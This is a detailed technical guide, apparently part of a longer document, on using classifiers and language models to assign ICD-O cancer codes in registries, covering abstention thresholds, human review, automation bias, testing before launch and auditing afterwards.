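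A registry can set a threshold on uncalibrated scores as long as higher scores mean fewer errors. Calibrated scores also let it predict how many errors it will accept. If 10,000 accepted reports have an average calibrated score of 0.985, the registry can expect about 150 errors among them.

**Refusal rules.** Hengartner and colleagues proved that, for any given coverage, the rule with the fewest errors accepts a report when the probability of its most likely code is above a fixed cut-off. The proof applies to the true probabilities, which are unknown, but a network's scores can replace them if they put the reports in the same order. Hengartner and colleagues also tried refusing every site with too few training examples. This increased the share of reports that could be coded with over 99% accuracy to 30%, from 20% with a cut-off alone. Accuracy exceeded 99.5% when only sites with over 1,000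 examples could pass.

**Training a model to abstain.** A network can also learn when to decline. SEER's coder has an extra output, "abstain", beside the ordinary codes. In training, the penalty for a report is

loss = (1 − a) × −log(p / (1 − a)) + α × log(1 / (1 − a))

where *p* is the probability the network gives to the right code, *a* is the probability it gives to abstaining, and α is the price of abstaining. Suppose the network gives the right code only 30%. Without abstaining, its loss is 1.20. If it moves half of all its probability to "abstain" and α is 0.5, its loss drops to 0.95, so training pushes it to abstain. On an easy report where the right code has 95%, the same move raises the loss from 0.05 to 0.37, so training pushes it to answer.

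*Why I'm not Answering* (2020) describes this method on reports from Louisiana and Kentucky, with further tests on reports from Utah and New Jersey. The developers adjust α during training to get the best accuracy while keeping abstentions below a limit. The same α can produce different abstention rates on different sets of reports, so a registry's coverage may differ from the developers'. According to the paper, abstaining on 30% of reports won't make a 70% accurate classifier perfect, because the network can't detect some errors in the labels and texts.

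**Conformal prediction.** This method gives each report a set of possible codes instead of one code, and the registry accepts the report only if the set contains a single code. To use it with a target of 98%:

1. Take 1,000 reports with known codes. For each, compute 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the right code.
2. Sort these 1,000 numbers from smallest to largest and take the 981st. Suppose it is 0.93.
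3. For each new report, keep every code whose probability is at least 1 − 0.93, or 7%.

The breast report with 71% for C50.4 and 24% for C50.9 would get a set containing both codes, so a person would choose between them. The method guarantees that, on average, the set contains the right code at least 98% of the time if the new reports resemble the 1,000, but reports from a new laboratory may not resemble them.

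The conformal prediction guarantee covers all the sets together, not the single-code sets alone. If 400 sets in 1,000 contain a single code and 20 of the 1,000 miss the right answer, all 20 could be among the 400, and the accepted codes would be only 95% accurate. A registry using this method still has to measure the accuracy of the accepted codes separately.

### The reports a metastasis classifier left to people

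In *Large-scale deep learning for metastasis detection in pathology reports*, Krawczuk, Fox and colleagues measured how a network's accuracy in detecting whether a report describes cancer that has spread changes when people handle the reports it scores low. They used 60,471 reports from four SEER registries. When the network handled every report, its average recall was 89.4%. When they left the 27.1% of reports that scored below 0.955 to people, recall on the rest rose to 96.9%. Precision rose from 86.4% to 95.1%, according to Hanson's slides.

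Hanson also breaks down the deferred reports by the answer that registrars had given.

| Registrars' answer | Reports | Left to people |
|---|---|---|
| Metastasis | 14,959 | 48% |
| No metastasis | 43,286 | 18% |
| Could not tell | 2,226 | 69% |
| All | 60,471 | 27% |

The network left most of the undecidable reports to people, which is reassuring, but it also left them nearly half of the reports that describe metastasis, so the 96.9% applies only to the easier half. Metastasis appears in about 25% of all the reports but only about 18% of the accepted ones. If a registry used only the accepted reports to estimate how often cancer spreads, its figure would be more than a quarter too low, even if every accepted answer were correct.

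An early incidence count that uses only automatically coded reports would also overrepresent cancers that are easy to code until people had reviewed the rest.

Precision above the threshold also varied by cancer. It was 96.1% for melanoma and 95.5% for breast cancer, but 92.1% for lung cancer. If the registry wanted at least 95% precision for every cancer, it would need a higher threshold for lung cancer.

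Raising the threshold brings progressively smaller gains. In an earlier National Cancer Institute test on 5,389 reports, leaving 9% to people raised accuracy on the same question from 90% to 94%, so the model would have been wrong on roughly half of the deferred reports. The next few percent would contain fewer errors, and registrars would spend more of their time confirming correct answers.

### Confidence scores from language models

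A trained classifier gives every code a probability. A general language model can be prompted to state its confidence, but a reply such as "95% confident" is generated text, and nothing ensures that the number matches how often the model is right. In the São Paulo test on animal tumours, Claude Haiku 4.5 was allowed to decline but still coded most of the diagnoses that were too vague to code. As with any other score, a registry can use stated confidence only after checking how often answers at "95%" are correct on its own reports.

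Another possible score is the probability the model gives to the tokens of its answer, if the provider makes this available. But if the model writes out its reasoning first, the final code may have a probability near 100% because it follows from the reasoning, even when the reasoning is wrong. Constrained decoding, which blocks invalid codes, can also inflate the probability. If the model gives valid codes only 10% of its probability in total, including 8% for C50.9, blocking the invalid codes raises C50.9 to 80%.

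Repeated runs of the same model show whether its answer is stable. If ten runs give C50.4 six times and C50.2 four times, the report should go to a person. But every run has the same gaps in knowledge, so a model that hasn't learned the rule for a breast tumour at 12 o'clock may give the wrong code, C50.9, all ten times.

Agreement between different models can be stronger evidence, depending on how often they make the same mistake. Suppose two models each code 90% of reports correctly, and the registry accepts a code when both give it.

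| | Reports on which they agree | Agreed codes that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Errors independent and spread over ten wrong codes | 81.1% | 99.9% |
| Half of each model's errors are the same wrong code on the same report | 90% | 94.4% |

When models make the same mistakes, the system accepts more codes without review but a larger share of them are wrong, so a high rate of agreement isn't a good sign in itself. British Columbia's system for sorting reports into tumour groups had this problem with cervix. Its results improved when those reports went to a large model regardless of the vote, so the small models had often agreed on a wrong answer. A trained classifier and a general language model probably share fewer mistakes, since one learned from registrars' codes and the other from general text, but a registry would have to measure the overlap.

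### Confident errors on rare cancers

A single threshold for all codes can meet its overall accuracy target and still accept many wrong codes for rare cancers. Suppose 100 of the 27,000 accepted reports in the earlier example have a rare cell-type code, and 40 of those codes are wrong. The other 26,900 reports contain 500 errors. Accuracy is then 98% overall but 60% for the rare code, and the registry's count of that cancer will be far too high. Sending those 100 reports to a registrar would take about two hours and remove the 40 errors, but would barely change overall accuracy.

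Setting a separate threshold for each code deals with this if there are enough test reports. To show with 95% confidence that a code is at least 97% accurate, the registry needs about 99 accepted test reports with that code and no errors. Even the very large test by Chandrashekar and colleagues had far fewer reports than that for more than a third of the cell types. For codes with so few reports, it is sensible to have a coder review every report.

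Applying conformal prediction to each code separately still requires at least 49 examples per code for a 98% target. The method adds any code with fewer examples to every report's set, so every set would contain more than one code and the registry could not accept any codes without review. The registry would first have to group rare codes into families.

To reach 97% accuracy in the 2025 study, SEER's abstaining network had to abstain on every report in some rare or easily confused classes. This stops it from adding false cases to those codes, but it can still assign real cases of those cancers to other codes. If 200 reports describe a rare tumour and the network confidently gives 20 of them a common code, those 20 pass the common code's threshold. They make up less than 0.1% of the accepted reports, but the rare cancer could lose up to 10% of its cases unless other records correct them.

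A threshold on the rare code can't catch these 20 reports, because the network gave them the common code. The registry has to look for them among the reports with that code. It could send a report to a person whenever the text contains the rare tumour's name or a synonym, or whenever the rare code is among the network's top three predictions, even if the common code scores far higher.

Screening for reportable cancers has the same weakness, as the Kentucky model's misses in rare cancers showed. Hands and colleagues also found that, among reports the older filter had rejected, the share that the model flagged differed between laboratories and had no clear relation to how many reports each one sent. A threshold set on pooled reports may therefore be too low for some laboratories.

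## Organising human review of suggested codes

Even with automated coding software like SEER's, about three quarters of reports still go to a person. The software has usually coded those reports too, so a registry has to decide whether to show the software's suggested codes, to whom, and who chooses the final code when the person disagrees with them.

### Who sees what

The arrangement that looks safest is for a registrar to read every report alongside its suggested codes and confirm or correct them. This catches errors that are plain from the text, such as a tumour in the left breast coded as right, but only if the registrar stays attentive, and it doesn't reduce the number of reports they have to read.

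Alternatively, coders review only the reports that the software codes with low confidence, as at SEER. This saves the most time, but coders then see the software's high-confidence errors only if they turn up in a random sample.

In blind coding, the registrar codes the report without seeing the software's suggestion, and a program then compares the two answers. Because the suggestion can't influence the registrar, the comparison misses only the errors that both make, such as those a classifier has learned from registrars' records. Blind coding takes more work than coding without software, since the registrar codes every report in full and somebody then has to settle the differences.

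When two registrars disagree on a code, a specialist usually decides, meaning a senior registrar or one who handles a single type of cancer. Kentucky used a third registrar for this when it checked its screening labels. Where one registrar confirms suggested codes, a registry can also have a specialist review the suggestions that the registrar rejects. This catches wrong corrections but misses errors in the suggestions that the registrar accepted.

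Registries can mix these arrangements. Gondara and colleagues recommend choosing cases for human review by the model's uncertainty or by how much a correct answer matters. A registry following that advice might accept codes for common breast cancers when the model's uncertainty is low, have someone confirm the code for every rare cell type, and have staff code all the cases in a cluster investigation without seeing the model's suggestions.

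### When a suggestion saves time

Showing a suggestion saves time if checking it is enough faster than coding from scratch to make up for the wrong ones:

time saved per report = time to code from scratch − (time to check + error rate × time to code from scratch)

A registrar who finds a wrong suggestion still has to code the report, so the average time per report is the checking time plus the error rate multiplied by the coding time. If coding takes 5 minutes, checking takes 3 and 20% of the suggestions are wrong, the average saving is 5 − (3 + 0.2 × 5), or 1 minute per report. The saving disappears when the error rate reaches 1 minus the ratio of checking time to coding time, which is 40% in this example.

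That limit matters for the reports that fall below a threshold and go to people, because their suggested codes are the least accurate. In the Louisiana test of a site classifier, about 44% of the codes were wrong in the lower-scoring half of the reports. With the same 5 minutes to code a report and 3 minutes to check a suggestion, showing those suggestions would add 12 seconds of work per report, so it may be better to hide them.

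The formula assumes that the reviewer codes the report from scratch whenever a suggestion is wrong. If only one field is wrong and fixing it takes a minute, the saving in the first example rises from 1 minute to 1.8. The formula also assumes that the reviewer catches every error. A reviewer who misses errors is faster because they spend no time correcting them, so a registry that measures only minutes per report will count careless checking as a time saving.

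Nebraska Medicine, a US health system, shelved an AI tool for its cancer registry after the pilot's accuracy peaked near 80%, according to Bruce (2026) in *The pilot we killed*. The health system's chief transformation and digital officer, Michael Hasselberg, told Gamble in *Inside Job* that it had deployed more than 25 generative AI tools built in-house, mostly for back-office work in which a person can catch mistakes before they affect patients.

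By the formula, a tool that is 80% accurate saves time only if checking takes less than 80% of the time coding takes. That seems achievable for a single pathology report. It is harder for a full abstract, because a registrar can't confirm the date of first treatment without finding the document that gives it, and finding documents is much of the work.

The amount of correction also depends on whether 80% accuracy refers to whole abstracts or individual items. If four abstracts in five are entirely right, most need no correction. If each of ten items is right 80% of the time, and errors are independent, only about 11% of abstracts are entirely right and the average abstract contains two mistakes. The registrar doesn't know which items are wrong, so has to check all ten.

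### Measured times

Suppose the proportions in the example hold everywhere, so that a tool always saves a fifth of the coding time. The saving then depends on the document:

| Work | Time from scratch | A fifth of it |
|---|---|---|
| Site and cell type from one pathology report | about 75 seconds | 15 seconds |
| One hospital case in Scotland | 7 to 8 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| One inpatient record in Taiwan | 22 minutes | 4.4 minutes |
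| One full US cancer abstract | about 2 hours | 24 minutes |

The Scottish figure comes from *Automated clinical coding* (2022) and the Taiwanese figure from *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026). The figure for abstracts comes from a vendor, John Snow Labs, in *Automated Cancer Registry Abstraction* (2026), but it falls within the range that US registrars gave in their own survey.

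Suggested codes probably save a smaller share of coding time on short texts, where reading takes most of the time with or without a suggestion. Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*, had 15 coders each code 20 Swedish hospital notes, some with a tool that suggested five to seven ICD-10 codes and some without. For the ten longer notes, of about 300 words, the tool cut the median time by 123 seconds, or 46%. For the ten shorter ones, of about 170 words, the median was 102 seconds without the tool and 119 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Registrars spend 65 to 90 seconds on a pathology report, which is closer to the time spent on the short notes, so suggestions probably won't save a registry much time on reports that a person will read anyway.

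*Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System* (2021) describes an earlier Taiwanese test in which suggestions improved the codes but didn't save time. Eight hospital coders took a median of 5 minutes 39 seconds per case without suggestions and 5 minutes 43 seconds with them, while their median F1 rose from 0.83 to 0.92. Six of the eight improved, but the most accurate coder's F1 fell from 0.98 to 0.95, and that coder took over a minute longer per case. With only eight coders, some of these differences are probably due to chance.

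In the largest trial, by Dai and colleagues, ten certified coders at a hospital in Taiwan coded 10,688 discharge summaries over 13 weeks. Each coder rotated weekly between coding by hand and using one of three models, and all three models made coding faster. PubMedGPT-2 saved the most time, although it scored an F1 of only 0.53 on summaries collected during the trial, compared with 0.75 for BioMistral. The formula predicts that a weaker model saves less time, because it leaves more to correct. Differences between weeks may explain the result, or coders may have corrected less than they should have. A registry that runs such a trial therefore needs to measure the accuracy of the final codes for each model separately.

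Better displays can also shorten checking, as in the British Columbia illustration, where marking the relevant sentences halves the reading time. However, registrars may then read only the marked sentences. If the software marks "left lower lobe" and "adenocarcinoma" but not "consistent with spread from colon", an incorrect code for primary lung cancer will look well supported.

### Automation bias

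People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it. Researchers call this automation bias and first described it in aviation.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

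Other studies have found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and again two weeks later with AI estimates. On average the AI made them more accurate. But in about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing the AI's. Earlier studies in other medical fields had found rates of 6% to 11%. Time pressure didn't make these switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced experts relied less on the AI.

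These were all tasks with images, and a sentence may be less ambiguous than an image. Beck, Eckman and colleagues tested something closer to registry work in *Bias in the Loop* (2025). They asked 2,784 people recruited online to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that software had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some participants only had to flag a wrong figure. Others also had to enter the right one, and they accepted more wrong figures. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, and bonus payments for accuracy made no consistent difference.

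Review screens often let a registrar accept a suggested code with one click, but rejecting it means searching a list of several hundred cell types and perhaps writing a reason. A registry can reduce this imbalance by letting the registrar reject a code with one click and send the report to a separate queue for coding.

Beck and colleagues took their hypotheses from research on survey coding, where staff have long checked codes that somebody else assigned to written answers. That research gives four reasons why a checker misses errors:

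- People try to save mental effort.
- They rely on rules of thumb, such as a first impression that the codes are good.
- They trust a source that they like or consider competent.
- They expect a system to be logical, so an odd code must have some reason behind it.

Some ICD-O rules are odd, so a registrar who sees an unexpected site code for a breast tumour may assume that it follows a convention they don't know.

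### The error that review leaves

The error rate after review depends on how good the system is and how much the reviewer lets through:

error left after review = system error rate × share of wrong suggestions that the reviewer misses

If 20% of the suggested codes are wrong and the reviewer misses 30% of those errors, 6% of the final codes are wrong, which is about the error rate of registrars working unaided. If only 5% of the suggestions are wrong and the reviewer still misses 30% of them, 1.5% of the final codes are wrong. In the mammogram experiment, readers were wrong on 55% to 80% of the images with a wrong suggestion. If reviewers missed errors at those rates and 20% of the suggestions were wrong, 11% to 16% of the final codes would be wrong.

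The formula leaves out the errors that reviewers add by changing correct codes. If a reviewer wrongly changes 1% of the correct suggestions from a system that is 95% accurate, the final error rate rises from 1.5% to about 2.5%.

Registrars probably miss a larger share of wrong codes as the system improves, because someone who has approved 50 correct codes in a row has little reason to read the next report closely. Halving the system's errors may therefore not halve the errors left after review.

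Nobody seems to have published the share of wrong ICD-O suggestions that registrars miss, but the evidence from hospital coding is encouraging. In the Taiwanese test with eight coders, the software alone reached an F1 of at most about 0.72, according to Chomutare and colleagues. Coders who used it reached 0.92, so they must have rejected many of its wrong codes. Part of their gain may not carry over to registries, because a hospital stay can need a dozen codes and suggestions remind the coder of diagnoses that are easy to forget, whereas a tumour has one site and one cell type. Chow and colleagues also found that pathologists gave almost the same answers without the model's suggestions.

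A registry can measure the share of wrong codes its registrars miss by adding deliberately wrong codes to the review queue. If registrars accept 25 of 100 such codes, they miss about 25%. The planted codes should be plausible, such as one that records the lung as the primary site when the cancer spread there from the colon. The registry has to remove them before they reach the database.

### What each arrangement costs

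To compare the arrangements using the two formulas, assume a registry has 1,000 reports. As before, coding a report takes 5 minutes, checking a suggestion takes 3 and 20% of the suggestions are wrong. Anyone who codes from scratch, including the specialist, gets 5% wrong, and a registrar who confirms suggestions misses 30% of the wrong ones. In the low-score arrangement, the software codes the higher-scoring half of the reports at 95% accuracy and people code the other half unaided. In blind coding, the software and the registrar make errors independently, and when both are wrong their codes match half the time.

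| Arrangement | Staff hours | Wrong codes left |
|---|---|---|
| A registrar codes everything, no software | 83 | 50 |
| A registrar confirms every suggestion | 62 | 67 |
| A registrar codes only the low-scoring half | 42 | 50 |
| A registrar codes everything blind, a specialist settles differences | 103 | 17 |

Confirming every suggestion gives the least accurate codes in this example and takes more time than coding only the low-scoring half. It would be more accurate than unaided coding only if registrars missed fewer than about one in five wrong suggestions. With a better system that got 5% of suggestions wrong, about 17 errors would remain after review, as few as with blind coding.

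The figure of 50 errors for the low-score arrangement is probably an underestimate, because the reports left to registrars are hard and they will get more than 5% of them wrong. But they would also get these reports wrong in the other arrangements, so this doesn't change the ranking much.

Blind coding removes two thirds of the errors and takes about a quarter more staff time than coding by hand. Few registries would have enough staff to do this for every report, but it makes sense for rare cancers and while a registry is deciding whether to trust the software.

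Registrars find few errors per hour when they review codes that are mostly right. In the earlier example, SEER-like software accepts 27,000 of 100,000 reports and miscodes 540 of them. If each check takes 40 seconds, reviewing all 27,000 takes 300 hours. Registrars who catch half of the errors would find 270, which is more than an hour of checking per error. That time would be better spent on rare codes, where a much larger share of the suggestions are wrong.

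### How registries divide the work today

Roman, Ali and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 117 cancer registries in the UK and the rest of Europe for *Automated data collection in cancer care* (2025), and 23 replied. Fifteen used some automation, and 11 of those used it to assign site and cell-type codes. Twelve of the 15 kept people in the process, and only one automated all its registrations. The abstract states that the 12 registries manually checked all the automated output, but the results section reports only that humans were involved, which could mean checking every code or just a few.

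Registries that use automation were probably more likely to reply, so the survey can't show how common it is in Europe. The researchers collected the answers between August and December 2022, before general language models were in wide use. Of the 15 registries with automation, 13 considered it time-efficient but only three said it improved their data quality. That fits the formulas, since review can easily save time without improving the codes.

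A newer system went into use on 8 October 2026 in Changzhou, eastern China, where local disease-control staff had previously assigned all ICD-O codes by hand. According to a Chinese news report, *AI辅助ICD-O-3智能编码在常州上线* (紫牛新闻, 2026), the system combines the DeepSeek-v4 language model with a medical knowledge graph (a network of linked medical facts) and coding rules. It codes each case while staff fill in the report form and attaches a confidence label to every code to guide human review.

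In the Changzhou pilot, the system automatically completed more than 85% of routine coding tasks, but the news report does not give its accuracy. If 70% of all cases were routine, the system would complete about 60% of the total. SEER's coder handles 23% to 32% of reports at about 98% accuracy, so Changzhou has either a much better coder, an easier mix of cases or a lower standard for accepting a code.

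Changzhou's system suggests an ICD-O code based on the disease the doctor reported, the pathology diagnosis and an existing ICD-10 code. If the ICD-10 code names the wrong organ, the suggested code may repeat the mistake, and comparing the two codes would not reveal it. Reviewers therefore need to check the suggestion against the pathologist's words.

Experts and checking software verify staff corrections before the model is retrained on them. This is safer than retraining on everything in the database, but the model learns only about errors that somebody noticed. If reviewers routinely accept a certain wrong code, the training data will contain no correction for it.

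### Staff who see only hard cases

Once software handles the easy cases, the cases left for registrars take longer on average, so workload norms based on the old mix no longer fit. In the US staffing survey, registrars said that a simple abstract takes 1.25 hours and a complicated one 2.5 hours. At those rates, the average caseload of 441 a year takes about 830 hours if half of the cases are simple. A registrar who receives only complicated cases can finish about 330 in the same time, so keeping the norm at 441 would require a third more work.

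John Snow Labs, which sells software for this task, presents 441 as the number of cases that one registrar can effectively handle. The figure comes from a survey, which reported it as an average across registries that were often short of staff and behind schedule, so it is a poor guide to capacity even with the present mix of work.

An outdated norm also makes review worse. Under time pressure, the pathology experts in the study by Rosbach and colleagues relied more on the AI's estimates. Registrars with too many hard cases would probably do the same, and the suggestions are least reliable on those cases.

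New registrars learn to code on ordinary breast and colon reports, which the software takes over, and they are also the people most easily misled by its mistakes. In a radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points across all participants but by 9.6 among students. Correct feedback raised the students' accuracy by 13 points.

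In Taiwan, coders with under ten years' experience were less satisfied with the software than senior coders, although Dai and colleagues had expected them to welcome it. This may be because experienced coders can use a suggestion to check their own answer, while juniors don't know whether to believe it. The trial had only ten coders, so the differences between groups are weak evidence. One coder close to retirement refused to use the software and left the trial, but use still rose from 37% of summaries in the first month to 91% in the third.

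Changzhou's system is meant to ease the disruption when local staff leave and their replacements need training. It may well do so for routine cases, since a newcomer can start with the software's suggested code. But human reviewers must be able to tell when that code is wrong, and a registry that trains fewer coders will have fewer people who can.

One remedy is to set aside some routine reports for people to code without seeing the software's codes. If the registry in the earlier example set aside 5% of its 27,000 automatically accepted reports, trainees would have 1,350 to practise on, about 34 hours of work at an experienced registrar's pace. They could then compare their codes with the software's and take the differences to a senior registrar. The same reports can be part of the registry's audit of accepted codes if a senior registrar also codes them.

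Experienced registrars need some of this work too. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people who had worked with AI were more bored and less motivated when they went back to working without it. Registrars will sometimes have to work without AI, for example when a supplier withdraws a model or a new edition of ICD-O introduces codes that the software was not trained on.

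## Testing before launch and auditing afterwards

A model's accuracy on one registry's reports is a poor guide to its accuracy on another's, as Kentucky found with the Seattle screening model. Each registry therefore has to test the model on its own reports before it accepts any codes without review. It also has to keep testing after launch, because laboratories, coding rules and software all change.

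### Building a reference standard

The test needs a set of reports whose correct codes the registry knows. Its finished records won't do, because their codes belong to tumours and not to single reports. Staff can build the set as follows:

1. Draw reports at random from those that pass screening, as they arrive from the laboratories, and spread the draw over the year.
2. Have two registrars code every report from its text alone, without seeing the software's codes or each other's. Let them answer "cannot be determined".
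3. Have a third registrar settle the disagreements, as Kentucky did in its 600-report audit, and reread some of the reports on which the first two agreed, since both may have made the same mistake.
4. Write down each convention that the third registrar had to decide.
5. Keep the reports away from whoever trains or adjusts the software.

The fourth step matters because coders often follow different unwritten rules. In *Application of Machine Learning to Auto-Code Injury Data in the e-CHIRPP System*, Mukhi, McFaull and colleagues (2025) describe software that codes accident descriptions from Canadian emergency departments. When they examined its errors, they found that some staff had coded injuries at building entrances as indoors and others as outdoors, so no software can match both groups.

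The random draw will contain few rare cancers, so the registry should add extra reports from them and then correct for having done so. Suppose the software gives rare or easily confused codes to 800 of a registry's 20,000 reports. Registrars check 400 of these and find 80 errors (20%). They also check 1,000 of the other 19,200 and find 20 errors (2%). Pooling the two samples gives an error rate of 7.1%, which is far too high because rare codes make up 29% of the sample but only 4% of the reports. Weighting each group by its real share gives the right figure:

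0.96 × 2% + 0.04 × 20% = 2.7%

Oversampling reports that the software coded as a rare cancer reveals false cases but not missed ones. To find missed cases, the registry can also oversample reports that mention that cancer but that the software coded as something else.

### How many reports to check

If registrars check *n* reports and find no errors, the registry can be 95% confident that the error rate is below *p* when

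(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Suppose registrars want to show that a system's error rate is below *p*. If they find no errors, they must have checked enough reports, *n*, that a system with an error rate of *p* would code them all correctly at most one time in 20. For an error rate of 2%, *n* is 149. If registrars find one error, they need 236 reports in total to show the same thing, and if they find two, 313.

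A test of 149 reports takes little work, but it rejects many good systems. A system with a 1% error rate has only a 22% chance of coding all 149 correctly. With 1,000 reports, the registry can allow up to 12 errors and still show that the error rate is below 2%, and the same system has about an 80% chance of passing.

Estimating an error rate takes more reports than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate a rate *p* to within *d* either way, the registry needs

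n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Estimating a rate of 2% to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, requires about 3,000 reports (3.84 × 0.0196 / 0.000025). If two registrars each spent 75 seconds on every report, they would need about 125 hours in total, plus the third registrar's time.

Even a sample of 3,000 reports gives little information about a rare cancer. In a registry with 20,000 reports a year, a code that appears 40 times would turn up about six times in the sample. If all six were right, the true error rate for that code could still be as high as 39%. The sample could also miss cases that the software had given some other code. If there were four of these, there is a 52% chance that none would be in the sample. A registrar can check all 40 reports in less than an hour and find exactly how many were given the code wrongly.

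### The parallel run

In a parallel run, registrars and the software both code every report, and the registrars don't see the software's codes. The registry publishes only the registrars' codes. The run takes little extra work, because the registrars would have coded the reports anyway. Its main drawback is that it delays any saving.

Statistical offices have long done this when they change how they code causes of death. CDC (2001) describes "bridge-coding" studies, in which staff classify one year's deaths under both the old and the new edition of a disease classification. The result is a comparability ratio for each cause:

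comparability ratio = count under the new method / count under the old method

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) did the same when it replaced the software that codes deaths in England and Wales in January 2020. It recoded 42,413 deaths from 2017, taking one week from each quarter to avoid seasonal effects.

| Cause of death | Old software | New software | Change | Comparability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
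| Infections | 430 | 345 | −19.8% | 0.80 |
| Nervous system | 2,625 | 2,776 | +5.8% | 1.06 |
| Cancers and other tumours | 11,625 | 11,681 | +0.5% | 1.00 |

Over 98% of deaths stayed in the same broad category, but the number attributed to infections fell by a fifth. A registry that looked only at overall agreement would have missed this drop. The sample was also too small to assess specific causes such as cancer of the palate.

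ONS changed its software and coding rules at the same time, so its comparison measures their combined effect. Much of the change came from new rules about sepsis. A cancer registry can separate the two effects by first running the new software under the old rules. It should also print the formula beside its ratios to avoid the inconsistency in the ONS report, where the text defines the ratio as old over new but the table divides new by old.

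Because both methods code the same cases, a parallel run can detect small shifts. The net change in a count depends only on the cases that move:

net change = cases moved in − cases moved out

95% margin = 1.96 × √(cases moved in + cases moved out)

Suppose registrars code 4,000 colon cancers, and the software removes 60 of them and adds 30 others. The count falls by 30, with a margin of error of 19, which is a fall of between 0.3% and 1.2%. Comparing this year's software count with last year's manual count would not reveal a fall this small, because chance alone moves a count of 4,000 by up to about 3%.

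The registry should compare the rates it would publish from each set of codes, since miscoded reports can also create duplicate cases or hide real ones. It can run both sets through the same consolidation and edit checks in a copy of the database, then calculate rates by site, sex and age group. The third registrar should read a sample of the reports that the software and the staff coded differently, to find out which was right.

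The registry can also use the results to adjust its earlier figures, as CDC suggests for causes of death. Multiplying the old colon cancer counts by 3,970 / 4,000 makes them comparable with the new ones. This is reasonable for recent years but less so for older ones, when staff may have coded differently.

### Launch criteria by site and cell type

A system can be ready to code breast cancers but not lymphomas, so the registry should judge readiness separately for each site and cell type. The criteria below are starting values that combine the limits suggested earlier for each use of the statistics with the sample sizes above.

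| Group | Condition for accepting codes without review |
|---|---|
| All cancers | The whole 95% range for the shift in the total lies within 0.5% either way |
| Each common site | The whole range for the shift in its count lies within 1% either way |
| Each common cell type | Error rate among accepted codes shown to be below 2% |
| Each large laboratory | Error rate among accepted codes shown to be below 2% |
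| Rare cell types | None: a registrar confirms every case |

The colon cancer example would fail, because its range extends to −1.2%. The registry could extend the run, or find out which wording causes the 60 losses and have people code those reports.

Testing the condition for sites takes a long time. If 2% of a site's cases move, half in and half out, the range fits within 1% only with at least about 770 cases. For a cancer with 1,000 cases a year, that takes about nine months. A registry can shorten the wait by running the software on last year's reports, provided that staff coded them without its suggestions and the developers didn't train it on them.

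Some cell types with too high an error rate will also, by chance, pass the test before launch. If 20 of the tested cell types have a true error rate of 2%, about one of them will pass, so the audit after launch has to catch it.

### Auditing accepted codes

After launch, registrars should keep checking a random sample of the codes that go through unreviewed. The sample has to include the reports with the highest confidence scores, which the quality check in SEER's shared software leaves out. To avoid automation bias, registrars should code the sampled reports without seeing the model's codes.

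For a registry that accepts 27,000 reports a year, auditing 250 reports a month would take one registrar about five hours each month. If the usual error rate is 2%, a month's sample will contain about five errors. Eleven or more would occur by chance only about once in seven years, so eleven is a sensible threshold for an alarm. If the error rate doubled to 4%, there would be about a 42% chance of an alarm in any given month and about an 80% chance of at least one within three months.

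A monthly audit of the whole registry is slow to detect a fault at one laboratory. To find such faults sooner, the registry can compare how often each code appears in a laboratory's reports with that laboratory's past rates. If a laboratory reports 400 breast cancers a quarter and 10% are usually lobular, the registry expects about 40 lobular cancers, with a standard deviation of 6. If the software codes only 15 as lobular, the count is more than four standard deviations below the expected number.

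The alarm level has to allow for the number of comparisons. With 50 laboratories and 40 common codes, the registry makes 2,000 comparisons a quarter. A limit of two standard deviations would produce about 90 false alarms a quarter, while a limit of four would produce about one every two years. Even an alarm that reflects a real change doesn't prove that the software is wrong, since a hospital may have opened a specialist clinic. A registrar can usually find the cause by reading 20 of the reports.

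A registry can often catch a fault before it affects the registry's codes by keeping a few hundred laboratory messages exactly as they arrived, with the codes the software gave them. After every update, staff rerun the software on these messages and explain any code that changes. The messages must be the originals because an update can change the text extracted from them, as happened to Hands and colleagues in Kentucky.

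The registry should decide in advance when to stop accepting codes, so that nobody has to argue about it during a failure.

| Sign | Trigger | What to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly audit | 11 or more errors in 250 reports | Automatic acceptance for the code or laboratory where the errors fall, or for all reports if they are scattered |
| Code frequencies | Four standard deviations from the usual share, and a registrar confirms errors | Automatic acceptance for that laboratory |
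| Stored messages | A changed code that nobody can explain | The update |
| New coding rules | The date they take effect | Automatic acceptance for the affected tumours, until the software passes a test on them |

Stopping all automated coding would give staff about 2,250 more reports to code each month, which would take 47 hours. A registry that has cut its staff to match the software's output may be unable to absorb this work, so it needs to keep some spare capacity.

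Corrections from the audit won't improve the software straight away. At a 2023 workshop for users of SEER's shared software, a developer said that registries' training data went to the model's developers twice a year, with no automatic feedback. Until the next version arrives, a registry has to work around a known error with its own rules, such as always sending certain reports to a person.

### Changes with a known date

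Some failures are predictable because the coding rules change on a published date. Updates come in most years, but there was none for 2025. NAACCR's *Guidelines for 2026 ICD-O-3.2 Histology Code and Behavior Update* (2025) apply to cancers diagnosed from 1 January 2026. They add no codes, only new terms for existing ones, such as leukaemia names based on genetic changes.

New terms can cause errors even when the codes stay the same, because software trained on older reports may never have seen the wording. *ICD-O-3.2 Heme/Lymph DB & Manual 2026 Updates* (Riddle, 2026) gives registrars in Iowa the example of high-grade oral epithelial dysplasia associated with human papillomavirus. The term is coded 8085/2 and is valid only for listed sites in the mouth. Software that has learned to treat "dysplasia" as harmless could reject such a report at screening, before anyone codes it.

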